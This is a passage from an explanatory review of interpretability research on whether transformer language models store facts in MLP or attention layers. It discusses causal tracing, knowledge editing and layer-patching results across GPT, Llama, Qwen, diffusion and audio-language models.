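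The MLP must therefore have held information about the first set that the later attention layer could still use. However, "above chance" is a weak result when a guess is right half the time, and it does not show how much of the remaining loss comes from changes in attention. The paper does not report the opposite hybrid, with the old attention weights and the new MLP, which would have been a useful comparison.

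In another experiment, the researchers copied the model every 50 steps during training, froze each copy's attention weights and trained only its MLP on sequences it had never seen. Copies from later in training learned the new sequences better, especially in large models. The attention layer had therefore learned something useful for sequences in general.

Attention seems to have learned to summarise the text so far. A simple linear classifier could identify which of 1,000 new sequences the model was reading with more than 80% accuracy from the attention output, but less than 50% from the MLP output. Many heads read the same positions in every sequence. This may help explain why MixiT, whose mixing is random and fixed, memorised almost as well as Frozen-QK in the earlier experiments.

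When the researchers set all attention weights to zero throughout training, the models failed to learn the sequences, as the earlier proof predicts.

They also varied the width of the MLP separately. Performance was much worse when the MLP had fewer neurons than the vectors had channels, but extra neurons beyond that point helped only slightly. The MLP therefore limits memorisation only up to a certain size. In these models, additional parameters helped most when they enlarged the attention and the MLP together.

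### Causal tracing and the first picture of factual recall

The claim that facts are in MLPs comes largely from experiments on trained language models. Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced the best-known method, causal tracing, in 2022. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, describe how it works:

1. The model processes a factual prompt normally, and the researchers save its activations.
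2. They run the prompt again with random noise added to the subject's embeddings, so that the right answer becomes less likely.
3. They repeat the noisy run but restore one saved activation, for example the output of one MLP layer at the last token of the subject.

If restoring an activation raises the probability of the right answer from 0.1 to 0.4, that activation's indirect effect is 0.3. In GPT models, Meng and colleagues found large indirect effects in early and middle MLP layers at the subject's last token. They also changed individual facts by editing the weights of an MLP layer, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored there.

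Later work added the role of attention. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) summarises the account that Mor Geva and others developed in 2023. In this account, early attention combines the tokens of a name at its last token. MLP layers, which store the facts, then add many facts about the subject to that token's vector. Finally, attention at the end of the prompt extracts the one fact that matches the relation in the prompt.

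Hase and colleagues reported in 2023 that editing often worked best in layers other than those causal tracing identified. A successful edit is weak evidence of where a fact is stored, since some change to an MLP's weights can imitate almost any effect on its output, as the rewriting of prompts showed. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit works if it changes a step the model needs, whether or not the fact is stored there.

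In 2024, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda described factual recall as a sum of contributions from several components. Some boost answers that fit the subject, others boost answers that fit the relation, and the right answer stands out because both boost it. This closely resembles Nichani and colleagues' attention-only construction. When a model assembles a fact this way, the fact is spread across several components, even if each contribution comes from a single location.

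### Tests on newer models

Choe and colleagues applied causal tracing to 17 models and found a possible exception to the usual pattern. In most GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs had the largest effect. In Qwen models, and in DeepSeek models based on Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, which in some models was larger than the effect of restoring MLP outputs. Blocking early attention at the subject's last token also made most of these models produce fewer words related to the subject. Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store many of their facts in attention.

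A third test in the same paper suggests the opposite. It restores the whole vector at the subject's last token but keeps either the attention output or the MLP output in its noisy state. The table shows how much this reduces the restoration effect when applied to the layers where each module's effects were most concentrated.

| Model | Attention kept noisy (%) | MLP kept noisy (%) |
|---|---|---|
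| GPT-2 XL | 31 | 70 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 89 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen 1.5B | 0 | 84 |

The MLPs matter far more than attention in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that this test underestimates attention because information can bypass it. But the results also make sense if early attention in Qwen only gathers the tokens of the subject's name. Blocking it would then remove input the MLPs need, and restoring it would return that input. In the third test, the restored vector already identifies the subject, so this attention adds little. None of the three tests can distinguish attention that stores a fact from attention that supplies the key for looking one up.

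*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests part of this explanation by tracing facts in two ordinary language models and two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words in any order and don't use a causal mask. In all four, the main early site was in the MLPs at the subject's last token, and a later site at the answer position was mostly in attention. Early attention also made a smaller contribution in Qwen and in Dream, which started its training from Qwen's weights. The early MLP site therefore doesn't depend on the causal mask or left-to-right training.

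In LLaDA-8B, attention and MLP layers seem to work together to recall a fact. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) added noise to the subject and then restored different groups of layers. Restoring only the first layer's attention recovered 0.238 on the paper's measure, restoring only the MLPs of the next eight layers recovered 0.781, and restoring both recovered 0.943. No single MLP layer had an effect much larger than 0.03, so a search for one layer that holds the fact would have pointed to the first attention layer. The paper instead concludes that the MLPs retrieve the fact using what this attention layer writes at the subject.

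Models that process speech show a similar division. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found the largest effects in the MLPs of the language model's middle layers, and smaller effects spread widely across attention layers.

Hochman and colleagues challenge the idea that each fact has a particular layer. For 2,000 facts in each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they looked for a minimal set of layers that must process the subject for the model to answer correctly. In all the other layers, they replaced the subject's vectors with those of a different subject. For example, if the model still named Merkel's mother tongue when those other layers received Bill Gates's vectors instead of Merkel's, it didn't need them for this fact.

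On average, Llama needed about five layers to recall a fact and Qwen needed about seven. The processing usually finished early, after layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, but 33% of Llama's sets of layers and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer between the first and last. For about 80% of the facts, a second set of layers also gave the right answer, and it was usually larger and deeper in the model.

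It is unclear whether a model uses these alternatives when nobody interferes with it. The method also treats each layer's attention and MLP as one unit, so it can't identify which of the two stores a fact. But it does show that finding one important MLP layer is not enough to locate a fact, because other layers may be just as necessary and a different set may be able to replace them all.

### Why trained models may favour MLPs

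Evidence from trained models mostly suggests that MLPs are the main store of facts, and the theorems offer possible reasons. An MLP can combine a subject with a relation even when several relations share the same answers, which is common in real facts. MLPs also hold most of a typical transformer's layer weights. If training used all parameters equally well, most stored information would end up in MLPs even if they had no special role. No experiment has yet distinguished between these explanations in a large model.

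Neither reason means that facts must be stored in the MLP. If a question's subject and relation are in separate tokens, the model needs attention or another token mixer to combine them, but value matrices and MLPs can both store the answer. The claim that facts are stored in MLPs is therefore at most a finding about where most of the storage seems to be in trained models, and it doesn't establish where a model stores any particular fact.
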